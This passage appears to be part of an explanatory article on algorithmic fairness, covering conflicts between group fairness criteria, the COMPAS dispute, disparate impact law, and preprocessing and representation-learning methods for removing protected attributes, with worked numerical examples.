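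Counterfactual fairness works only if the causal model is right, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying one is a strong assumption. Hardt and colleagues had chosen an oblivious criterion partly to avoid such assumptions. Researchers also disagree about how much causal modelling adds. One paper argues that counterfactual fairness is "basically demographic parity", but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that view.

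### Why the group criteria conflict

The group criteria all describe the same few counts of people, so fixing some of the rates determines others. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. There are pN people with the positive label, and the decision maker selects TPR × pN of them. It also selects FPR × (1 − p)N people with the negative label. The predictive value is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

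PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Solving for the false positive rate gives an identity that Chouldechova used in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR, where p is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

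For example, suppose the predictive value and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 50 people have the positive label and the decision maker selects 30 of them. For those 30 to be 60% of everyone selected, the decision maker must also select 20 of the 50 people with the negative label, a false positive rate of 0.4. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2, so the decision maker selects 12 of the 20 positives and 8 of the 80 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.1. A person with the negative label is therefore four times as likely to be selected in the first group as in the second. With a better predictor, the decision maker could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.1 and keep its true positive rate at 0.6, but its predictive value would then rise to 30/35, or about 0.86, compared with 0.6 in the second group.

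Demographic parity similarly conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With unequal base rates, the selection rates are equal only when TPR equals FPR, and the decisions are then no better than a lottery at finding people with the positive label.

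Using scores instead of yes-or-no decisions does not avoid the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for people with the positive label in both groups, and the same average score for people with the negative label. They proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short calculation shows why. Let u be the average score of the positives and v that of the negatives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so pu + (1 − p)v = p, which rearranges to

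v = (1 − u) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose two groups have different base rates, but positives have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives. The scores can then be calibrated in both groups only if every positive scores 100% and every negative scores 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying these three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

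Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the criteria together, but do not ensure it. Both groups at the clinic have a base rate of 20%, but the clinic still fails three of the criteria because its test is less informative about group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results became widely known because of COMPAS, a risk score made by Northpointe. Many American courts and other authorities use it to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, so here a false positive harms the defendant. Race is not among its inputs. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were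 Black or white.

Both were right. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. Given these base rates, the identity implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants, even if the predictive values and true positive rates were equal. The true positive rate was higher for Black defendants, which widens the gap further. Chouldechova also found substantial imbalances at the higher cutoff for "high risk" preferred by some critics, who said ProPublica's was too low.

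She also calculated how unequal error rates can affect prison sentences. If a high-risk rating adds ten months, then in the example with false positive rates of 0.4 and 0.1, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of four extra months in one group and one extra month in the other.

The mathematics does not determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly did not recommend one. Kusner and colleagues questioned the label instead. If race affects who gets the positive label, for example through closer policing of some neighbourhoods, they would predict from factors that race does not affect, and the conflict over the original label would no longer matter. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosophy encyclopedia entry, says that the controversy jump-started the field and led many researchers to assume that some formula must be important to fairness, an assumption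 other scholars dispute.

### Group-specific thresholds

An engineer can pursue the chosen criterion before, during or after training. Preprocessing changes the data, and the engineer can then train any model on them. A constraint during training can preserve more accuracy, because the engineer optimises for accuracy and fairness together, but it requires access to the training process. Postprocessing changes the decision rule without changing the predictor.

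Hardt and colleagues developed a postprocessing method that needs only each person's score and group, plus past statistics on how scores relate to labels. To achieve equal opportunity, a lender picks a target, such as approving 70% of the people who would repay. For each group, the lender finds the cutoff that 70% of the people who would repay exceed. It then repeats this for other targets and keeps the most profitable one. The cutoffs usually differ between groups.

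Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because two rates must match across groups and each group has only one cutoff to adjust. Where necessary, the method therefore uses two cutoffs per group, approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and deciding by lottery for those in between. Even then, the shared rates can be no better than the predictor's rates for the group it predicts worst.

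The clinic's test flags 5% of healthy people in group A and 30% in group B. If the true positive rate stays at 80% in both groups, the clinic can equalise the odds only by making its decisions about group A worse. It could randomly cancel one in 15 flags in group A and randomly flag four in 15 of the unflagged people. On average, it would still flag 16 ill people in group A, but it would flag 24 healthy people instead of four, and nobody in group B would benefit.

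Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a loan is profitable when the borrower has more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. The most profitable rule used a different cutoff for each racial group. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not default, it made qualifying much harder for Black people than for white or Asian people. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

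These losses resemble the price of fairness, except that they include only the lender's profit and leave out what a loan is worth to the borrower. Hardt and colleagues thought the lender should bear them. A lender that predicts badly for a small group has little reason to improve its predictions if it can reject the group's members, but under equal opportunity its mistakes cost it money.

Group-specific thresholds use the protected attribute, whereas preprocessing tries to remove it. A lender that uses these thresholds must know each applicant's race when it decides, and two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race. To set thresholds for equal opportunity, the lender also needs reliable data on which past borrowers repaid. An engineer can remove information about race without repayment data, but the result is closer to demographic parity than to equal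 opportunity.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender that sets its cutoffs by race risks a claim of *disparate treatment*, the American legal term for intentional discrimination. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, explains how an employment case can proceed when the employer has not admitted discriminating. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified and were turned down, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant must prove that it is a pretext. Courts usually consider what the employer would have done if the protected attribute had been different and all other facts the same. Counterfactual fairness uses a similar comparison, but also changes the facts that the attribute caused.

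*Disparate impact* concerns practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, even if unintentionally. The applicant first shows a disparity in selection rates. The employer can respond with a business justification, but the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that serves the same purpose. A common rule of thumb for the first step is that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The clinic's rates of 20% and 40% would fail this test. Demographic parity is stricter than disparate impact law, which allows unequal rates if the employer can justify them.

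European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, and nobody has to prove intent. The rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

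In the United States, the federal government began to turn against disparate impact with an executive order in April 2025, and its agencies followed in 2026. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a Justice Department opinion of 9 June on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the opinion, the doctrine properly covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This would reduce disparate impact to a way of detecting disparate treatment. The opinion also presumes that aptitude tests are related to the job. The doctrine began with a Supreme Court case about an employer that introduced such tests on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect.

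The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Other agencies have already acted. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department now requires intent. The health department has dropped disparate impact from its civil rights rules, a change that KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has narrowed its fair-lending rules, and two organisations sued over this on 29 October, according to Rouzer's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback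 of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

However, an agency cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the change in policy, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions still protect workers when employers use AI to screen them. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits, but they must first file a complaint with the EEOC. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* cites data showing that only four of every 100 plaintiffs who litigate a discrimination claim to its conclusion obtain any relief.

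## How preprocessing removes information about an attribute

The simplest preprocessing is to delete the protected attribute's column before training. This often fails because other columns can be proxies that partly reveal the attribute. In American redlining, lenders refused mortgages in postcodes where most residents were minorities, so they could discriminate by race without checking any applicant's race.

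Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use ten made-up job applicants as a running example. Grouped by the type of job, the past decisions look like this:

| Job type | Men accepted | Women accepted | Everyone accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Healthcare | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Education | no applicants | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
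| All | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

Suppose the employer deletes the sex column and trains a model that predicts the more common past decision for each type of job. The model accepts everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job and rejects everyone who applied for one in education, so it accepts all five men and two of the five women. The gap in acceptance rates grows from 40 percentage points in the records to 60 in the predictions, even though the model had no access to anyone's sex.

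The employer could delete the proxy as well. Ethnicity would still predict the past decisions well, since they were positive for five of the six native applicants and one of the four others. A model that accepts all six native applicants accepts three men and three women, which closes the gap between the sexes, but it rejects everyone who is not native. It reproduces eight of the ten past decisions, one fewer than before. Kamiran and Calders use this kind of deletion only as a baseline for better methods. They also point out that Australia's Sex Discrimination Act covers unfavourable treatment based on characteristics that generally go with a person's sex, so deleting the sex column would not be enough to comply.

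### Changing the labels or their weights

The better methods need the protected attribute, at least during training, because an engineer can't remove a dependence without measuring it. Two of them keep the features unchanged and change how the model learns from the labels. Both are meant to make the training labels satisfy demographic parity.

*Massaging* changes some of the labels in pairs, one from each group. The number of pairs is the gap in acceptance rates, multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of people. For the ten applicants, that is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10, or one pair. A simple probabilistic model first scores everyone's chance of acceptance. The engineer switches the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) to accepted and the accepted man with the lowest score (69%) to rejected, which leaves three acceptances in each group. These are the borderline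 cases, so changing them should reduce accuracy only slightly.

*Reweighing* keeps every label but makes some records count for more than others. The weight of a record is

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so under independence accepted women would make up 30% of the records. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5.

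| | Actual records | Expected under independence | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Some training algorithms can't handle weights. For these, the engineer can duplicate some records and drop others until the four groups reach their expected sizes. The engineer can choose these records at random or start with the borderline cases, which is called *preferential sampling*.

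Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions. If the employer again deletes the sex column and predicts from job type, massaging reduces the gap from 60 points to 40, because the model accepts only the board applicants, three men and one woman. Reweighing does not change the predictions. In healthcare, for example, the accepted records have a combined weight of 2.25 and the rejected one has a weight of 2, so the model still accepts all three people.

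Larger experiments gave similar results to the ten-record example, which is too small to judge a method. Kamiran and Calders trained models on altered census and crime data and tested them on unaltered data. Massaging and preferential sampling worked especially well, reducing the gap with minimal loss of accuracy. Unlike the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, the trained models did not require a new applicant's sex as an input.

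### Repairing features by rank

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) keep the labels and change the features. They reason that if nobody can predict a person's group from the features, decisions based on those features can't favour one group. They measure predictability by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, which is 50% for random guessing.

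The repair works on one numerical feature at a time. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group and gets a new score, which is the median of the scores that the different groups have at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Take two groups of five people who sit the same test:

| Rank in group | Score in A | Score in B | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, A | Half repair, B |
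|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 60 | 76 | 84 | 68 |
| 2 | 80 | 56 | 68 | 74 | 62 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 48 |
| 5 | 52 | 40 | 46 | 49 | 43 |

After full repair, both groups have the same five scores, so a person's score no longer gives any information about their group. An employer who interviews everyone with a score of at least 60 would interview four people from A and one from B using the original scores, but three from each group using the repaired scores.

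The fourth person in A and the first in B both scored 60, and the repair gives them 52 and 76. A cutoff of 60 on the repaired scores selects the same people as cutoffs of 70 for A and 50 for B on the original scores. With a single feature, rank repair therefore has the same effect as group-specific thresholds set for demographic parity, and the employer still has to know each applicant's group to compute the repaired score. Feldman and colleagues compare rank repair with a Texas rule under which the state university admits the top tenth of every high school class. That rule ranks applicants within their school, and school is correlated with race.

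When groups differ in size, the number of ranks equals the size of the smaller group. The engineer divides the larger group into that many buckets and uses each bucket's median score.

Full repair can discard information that the employer needs, so there is also *partial repair*, which moves each score only a fraction λ of the way:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score.

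The last two columns of the table use λ = 0.5. With a cutoff of 60, group A gets three interviews and group B gets two. This version preserves the order within each group. An alternative moves each person's score part of the way through the list of scores that occur at their rank. This creates no new values, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on a firefighters' promotion exam and on credit and census data. They reported higher accuracy than earlier methods at any chosen level of fairness. They had to drop features that have no natural order and so cannot be ranked. Repairing each feature separately also preserves the relationships between features, which may still reveal the group.

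### Random changes within limits

Rank repair sets no limit on how far a score can move. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) makes such limits explicit. Its method takes a person's group G, features X and label Y, and randomly draws new features X̂ and a new label Ŷ. The probabilities for this draw depend on all three inputs, and the task is to choose them well.

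One constraint limits discrimination. For every group g and both values y of the label,

|P(Ŷ = y | G = g) / P_target(y) − 1| ≤ ε.

If the target is to approve half of all applicants and ε is 0.1, every group's approval rate must lie between 45% and 55%. Another constraint limits the distortion of each record. The engineer defines a function δ that measures how bad a given change is, and requires that

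E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | G = g, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c,

where E is the average over the random draws. For example, δ could be 1 for turning a very low credit score into a very high one and 0 for smaller changes, in which case c is the largest permitted probability of such a jump. The limit applies to every combination of group, features and label, so a low average can't hide drastic changes to a few unusual people.

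Among the transformations that meet both constraints, the method picks the one that loses the least utility. Utility here means how closely the overall distribution of the new records matches that of the old ones, not what anyone gains from a decision. A close match is meant to make a model trained on the new records resemble one trained on the originals.

The two constraints can conflict, as in the example of the ten job applicants. Suppose the target is their overall acceptance rate of 60%, only labels may change, and each changed label counts as a distortion of 1. Changing each rejected woman's label with probability 1/3 and each accepted man's with probability 1/4 would bring both groups to 60% on average. But if c is 1/4, the women's acceptance rate can reach only 55%. Their rejection rate of 45% is then 1.125 times the target of 40%, so no solution exists unless ε is at least 0.125.

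Without the distortion limit, the engineer could replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. This would give perfect parity and leave the overall distribution intact, but a loan applicant would get a decision based on somebody else's finances.

Calmon and colleagues show that under mild conditions the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution efficiently. They met all three goals at once on census data and on the criminal records behind the COMPAS dispute. In the criminal records, the transformation lowered the recorded reoffending rate most for young Black men. They used the original overall rate as the target. They acknowledged that this risks perpetuating bias in the data, but how to choose a fairer target is largely an open question.

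### Learned representations

All of these methods produce a table that still looks like the original. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) instead replace all of a person's features with a *representation*, a new list of numbers. They envisaged that an impartial party with access to the protected attribute would build the representation, and that a vendor would see only the representation and could train any model on it.

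The method places a number of *prototypes*, which are like imaginary people, among the real ones. A person's representation is a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, with higher values for closer prototypes:

P(prototype k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / sum over all prototypes j of exp(−d(x, vⱼ)).

Here vₖ is the position of prototype k and d is a measure of distance. If a person is at distances of 1 and 2 from two prototypes, their representation is (0.73, 0.27).

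Training moves the prototypes around to minimise a weighted sum of three terms, A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y:

- L_z measures disparity. For each prototype, take its average probability in each group, and add up the absolute differences between the groups.
- L_x measures lost information. Rebuild each person's features as a weighted average of the prototypes, and add up the squared errors.
- L_y measures prediction error. Each prototype has its own estimate of the label, and a person's prediction is the average of these, weighted by the person's probabilities.

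The engineer chooses the weights A. If L_z is zero, both groups have the same average probability for every prototype. Each prediction is a weighted sum of prototype probabilities, so the average prediction is also the same in both groups.

One task in the 2013 experiments was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. For every prototype, the average probability of being mapped to it differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues then predicted people's age group from a representation built for the income task. Compared with a model trained on the original features, the disparity between the sexes fell by more than 97% and accuracy by less than 7%.

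### Training against an adversary

L_z compares only averages, so it can miss other differences between groups. Adversarial training uses a second model, the *adversary*, to detect any differences it can. An encoder turns features into a representation, from which a predictor estimates the label and the adversary predicts the group. The engineer trains the adversary to predict the group as accurately as possible, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail while keeping the predictor accurate.

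Changing the adversary's task changes which kind of fairness the encoder learns. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) matched different adversarial objectives to demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and found that the choice of objective was crucial to the results. For instance, an adversary that predicts group membership among people with the same label pushes the encoder towards equalized odds and lets it keep group differences that the label explains.

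A recent system applies the idea to tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that train once on a huge number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training, using some labelled rows as examples. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called FairTFM, trained on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, the training procedure treats a random column as the protected attribute. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary flips the sign of the training signal as it passes back to the encoder, so the same update that improves the adversary's guesses also changes the encoder to make them worse. A bank that uses FairTFM marks the sex column in its example rows and doesn't need to supply the sex of new clients.

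The main test used 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, one for each combination of five outcomes (such as income or employment), three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. The number λ is the adversary's weight in training. The gaps below are differences between groups, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
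|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| FairPFN (trained for counterfactual fairness) | 69.0% | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

FairTFM loses between 5.3% and 10.6% of its accuracy relative to TabPFNv2.5. Some of this loss is probably due to its small size rather than the adversary. Kenfack and colleagues trained the same small network without the fairness components and compared the two on ten tasks. With λ at 0.7, FairTFM was about as accurate as that network and had smaller gaps, but with λ at 25 it was clearly less accurate.

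To check what the encoder had removed, new models were trained to predict the protected attribute from its representation. Their predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.78 with the original features, 0.75 with the representation from an otherwise identical encoder trained without the constraint, and 0.54 with FairTFM's at λ = 25. The AUC for predicting the label fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, but that was at λ = 0.7, so the two results don't show that a single setting can both hide the attribute and keep the label predictable.

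They also used FairTFM's representations as preprocessing for other models that predicted incomes in Alabama. With XGBoost as the final model and sex as the protected attribute, these representations gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the 2013 prototype method. Correlation Remover, a tool that subtracts whatever is linearly correlated with the protected attribute, made XGBoost much less fair. The tool worked best with logistic regression, a linear model.

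An adversary that cannot separate the groups in the training data may still be able to separate them among new people. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap in selection rates, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. The method, FRG, uses most of the training data to build a representation and train an adversary, then measures how well the adversary separates the groups in held-out data.

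This limits all later uses of the representation. Any yes-or-no decision based on the representation could serve as a guess about the group, so if the best possible adversary guesses "group A" for 60% of group A and 50% of group B, no such decision can have a gap of more than ten points. FRG computes a confidence interval for this worst gap. If the interval stays within ε, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try another candidate, because repeated testing would eventually let a bad one through by luck.

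Luo and colleagues ran FRG with δ at 0.1 on two census datasets and one health insurance dataset, training on 20 random samples for each setting. The gap stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs, even when the task was to guess the protected attribute, and FRG returned a solution at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods, including the one by Madras and colleagues, exceeded the limit too often, even where they had met it on validation data. One competing method, FARE, also stayed within the limits, but the bounds it certified were often several times looser than the user wanted. FRG's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the test uses a trained approximation.

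### Erasing directions inside a model

Large neural networks turn each text, image or record into a list of numbers before they make a prediction. Retraining such a network against an adversary can take a lot of compute, so another family of methods, called *concept erasure*, edits these internal representations directly.

A list of numbers is a point in space, and a simple method removes the direction in which the groups differ. Suppose that the average representation is (4, 3) in one group and (0, 0) in the other. The direction from one to the other, scaled to length 1, is u = (0.8, 0.6). For each person's representation z, the engineer computes

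z − (z · u)u,

which subtracts the part of z that lies along u. The first group's average becomes (0, 0), the same as the second group's. A person at (5, 0) moves to (1.8, −2.4) and keeps only the information at right angles to u.

Methods differ in how they find the directions to remove. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict the group. LEACE computes a projection in one step from the covariances between the representation and the attribute. Both target linear classifiers, so a nonlinear model might still recover the group. For example, if half of group A is at −1 and half at +1 while everyone in group B is at 0, both groups average 0 and a linear method removes nothing, even though the values fully separate the groups.

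To deal with this, *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) first transforms the representation by computing the cosines of many random linear combinations of its numbers, a standard way to approximate what statisticians call a kernel. In the example, the cosine is 0.54 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, so the averages now differ. KINDER then computes each group's average in this larger space, finds the main directions in which the averages differ and projects them out. It can also remove differences in how spread out the groups are. Once the engineer has fixed the projection, they can apply it to new people without knowing their group.

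Two of the experiments used BERT, a language model. The Bios task is to predict people's occupations from short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. The Moji task is to classify the sentiment of tweets, with race, inferred from dialect, as the protected attribute. KCE is an earlier kernel method. Each gap is the largest difference in true positive rate between groups for any class, in percentage points.

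| Method | Bios accuracy | Bios gap | Moji accuracy | Moji gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unedited | 80.9% | 47.3 | 80.1% | 25.6 |
| INLP | 80.7% | 45.5 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 79.9% | 26.3 |
| KCE | 79.8% | 49.3 | 79.2% | 23.6 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 79.2% | 16.7 |

The earlier methods barely changed the gaps, and some made them slightly larger. KINDER reduced them more, but on Bios it still left a gap of 41.5 points for one occupation. When Mogharabin and colleagues averaged the gaps across all occupations, LEACE had a smaller average on Bios than KINDER, 14.5 points compared with 15.2. KINDER's gain in accuracy on Bios may come partly from the cosines, which give the final classifier more features.

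Results on hospital records depended on how KINDER was used. When it was part of the network during training, accuracy stayed at 92%, and a score that averages four kinds of disparity between racial groups fell from 23.2 to 15.4. With a new linear classifier on top of the edited representation, accuracy was only 80.6% and the disparity score was 22.5. In a related task of predicting a number, KINDER reduced the average error slightly, from 2.59 to 2.52, but the error for the worst-off combination of race, sex and age rose from 5.55 to 7.01.

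### Why there is no overall ranking

These results come from different datasets, protected attributes and measures of fairness, so they can't show which method is best overall. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for documenting such methods, argues that no general leaderboard can exist because what counts as bias depends too much on the context. Researchers also tend to compare new methods with the same few established ones, most of them from 2016 to 2019.

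The older methods are still easy to obtain, since the widely used software toolkit AIF360 includes reweighing, rank repair, the prototype method and the randomised transformation. Choosing between them is harder because their documentation is incomplete. Defrance and colleagues searched the documentation of AIF360 and four other toolkits for basic facts about each method, and could not find which definition of fairness reweighing or rank repair is meant to satisfy.

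## What removal guarantees and where it fails

Some facts hold for every removal method and dataset. The simplest is that in the ideal case, where a representation Z is independent of the group G, each value of Z is equally common in both groups.

### The guarantee

If Z is independent of G, every decision computed from Z alone satisfies demographic parity. To prove this, let h(z) be the probability that a decision rule selects a person whose representation is z. The rule has no other input, so h is the same for both groups, and the selection rate of group a is

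P(D = 1 | G = a) = sum over all z of h(z) × P(Z = z | G = a).

Independence means that P(Z = z | G = a) = P(Z = z | G = b) for every z, so the sum for group b has the same terms as the sum for group a. The proof does not depend on h, so the guarantee also covers rules that someone else writes later for another purpose, including rules meant to discriminate.

Z is rarely exactly independent of the group, but the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose Z has three possible values, whose shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in group A and 40%, 30% and 30% in group B. The *total variation distance* between the groups is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 10 percentage points. No decision based on Z can have a larger gap in selection rates, and a rule that selects only people with the first value has this gap. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, use this distance to measure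 how well a representation hides the group.

They also warn that hiding the group does not make decisions fair by every definition. For example, two groups of 100 job applicants might each have 50 qualified members, and the representation might reduce each applicant to a single digit. In group A the qualified applicants have a 1 and the others a 0, while in group B the digits are reversed. Half of each group has a 1, so the digit is independent of the group. An employer who hires everyone with a 1 satisfies demographic parity, but hires all the qualified members of A and none of the qualified members of B.

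Parity also doesn't guarantee that anyone is treated well. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. Parole rates are equal across groups, yet each defendant has a legitimate complaint that doesn't depend on how the judge treated anyone else.

### Testing whether the attribute is gone

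Before relying on the guarantee, an engineer has to check how much information about the attribute remains. Feldman and colleagues linked such a check to the four-fifths (80%) rule of thumb from disparate impact law.

Let β be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group and γ that of the other group. At or beyond the limit of the rule, β ≤ 0.8γ, which is the same as γ ≥ 1.25β. Now treat the decision as a guess about group membership: guess "advantaged" for everyone selected and "disadvantaged" for everyone rejected. The guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − γ of the other. Its balanced error rate, the average of the two, is

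(β + 1 − γ)/2 ≤ (β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

A decision that breaks the four-fifths rule while selecting at least a share β of the disadvantaged group can be used to predict group membership with an error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. The test therefore checks whether any predictor can reach an error rate that low. If none can, no decision based on the same data can break the rule while selecting at least that share of the disadvantaged group.

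If the clinic gives an appointment to everyone its test flags, it selects 20% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing "B" for everyone selected and "A" for everyone else is wrong for 20% of A and 60% of B, an average error of 40%. This is below the 47.5% threshold for β = 0.2, so these data fail the fairness test.

The test is weak when few people are selected. If an employer hires 1% of one group and 2% of the other, the ratio is far below four fifths, but the corresponding guess has an error rate of 49.5%. An auditor would need very many records to distinguish this from coin-tossing. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this weakness by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and not hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

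More generally, the test refers to the best possible predictor, but an auditor has only the predictors they have tried. Suppose the data have two yes-or-no columns. Everyone in group A has the same answer in both columns, half of them "yes" and half "no". Everyone in group B has one "yes" and one "no", and half have the "yes" first. Each column by itself is independent of the group, so repairing the columns one at a time would change nothing. Logistic regression on both columns does no better than guessing, but a small decision tree that checks whether the two answers match identifies everyone's group. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that two sets of features can each rule out unfair decisions on their own but together permit a maximally unfair one.

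A failed attempt to recover the attribute is therefore evidence only about decoders of the kind the auditor used. Feldman and colleagues found that better classifiers made their test more sensitive, and they welcomed this because the same progress that lets algorithms discriminate more subtly also helps auditors catch them. But after an engineer releases a representation, someone with a stronger model, or with more examples of people whose group is known, may recover an attribute that looked erased.

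Data can also contain far more information about a group than the column names suggest. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) report that models predicted patients' sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.98 or higher, and race (white or non-white) with an AUC of about 0.94 or higher, where 0.5 is random guessing. A hospital that deletes the race column from a file of chest X-rays therefore removes very little of the information about race. Other images contain less information about a group. For predicting sex from photographs of the retina, the AUC was only 0.64.

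### The cost when base rates differ

If removal succeeds completely, it enforces demographic parity, which forces errors when the groups' base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019 that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the gap between the base rates.

The proof is short. In a group of 100 people with 50 positives, a rule that selects 35 people makes at least 15 errors, because it rejects at least 15 positives. In general, a rule that selects a share s of a group with base rate p has an error rate of at least |s − p|. Under parity, s is the same for both groups, so

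error in A + error in B ≥ |s − p_A| + |s − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

The last step holds because going from p_A to p_B by way of s can't be shorter than going directly. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is at least 0.3:

| Share selected in each group | Minimum error, A (base rate 0.5) | Minimum error, B (base rate 0.2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
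| 50% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

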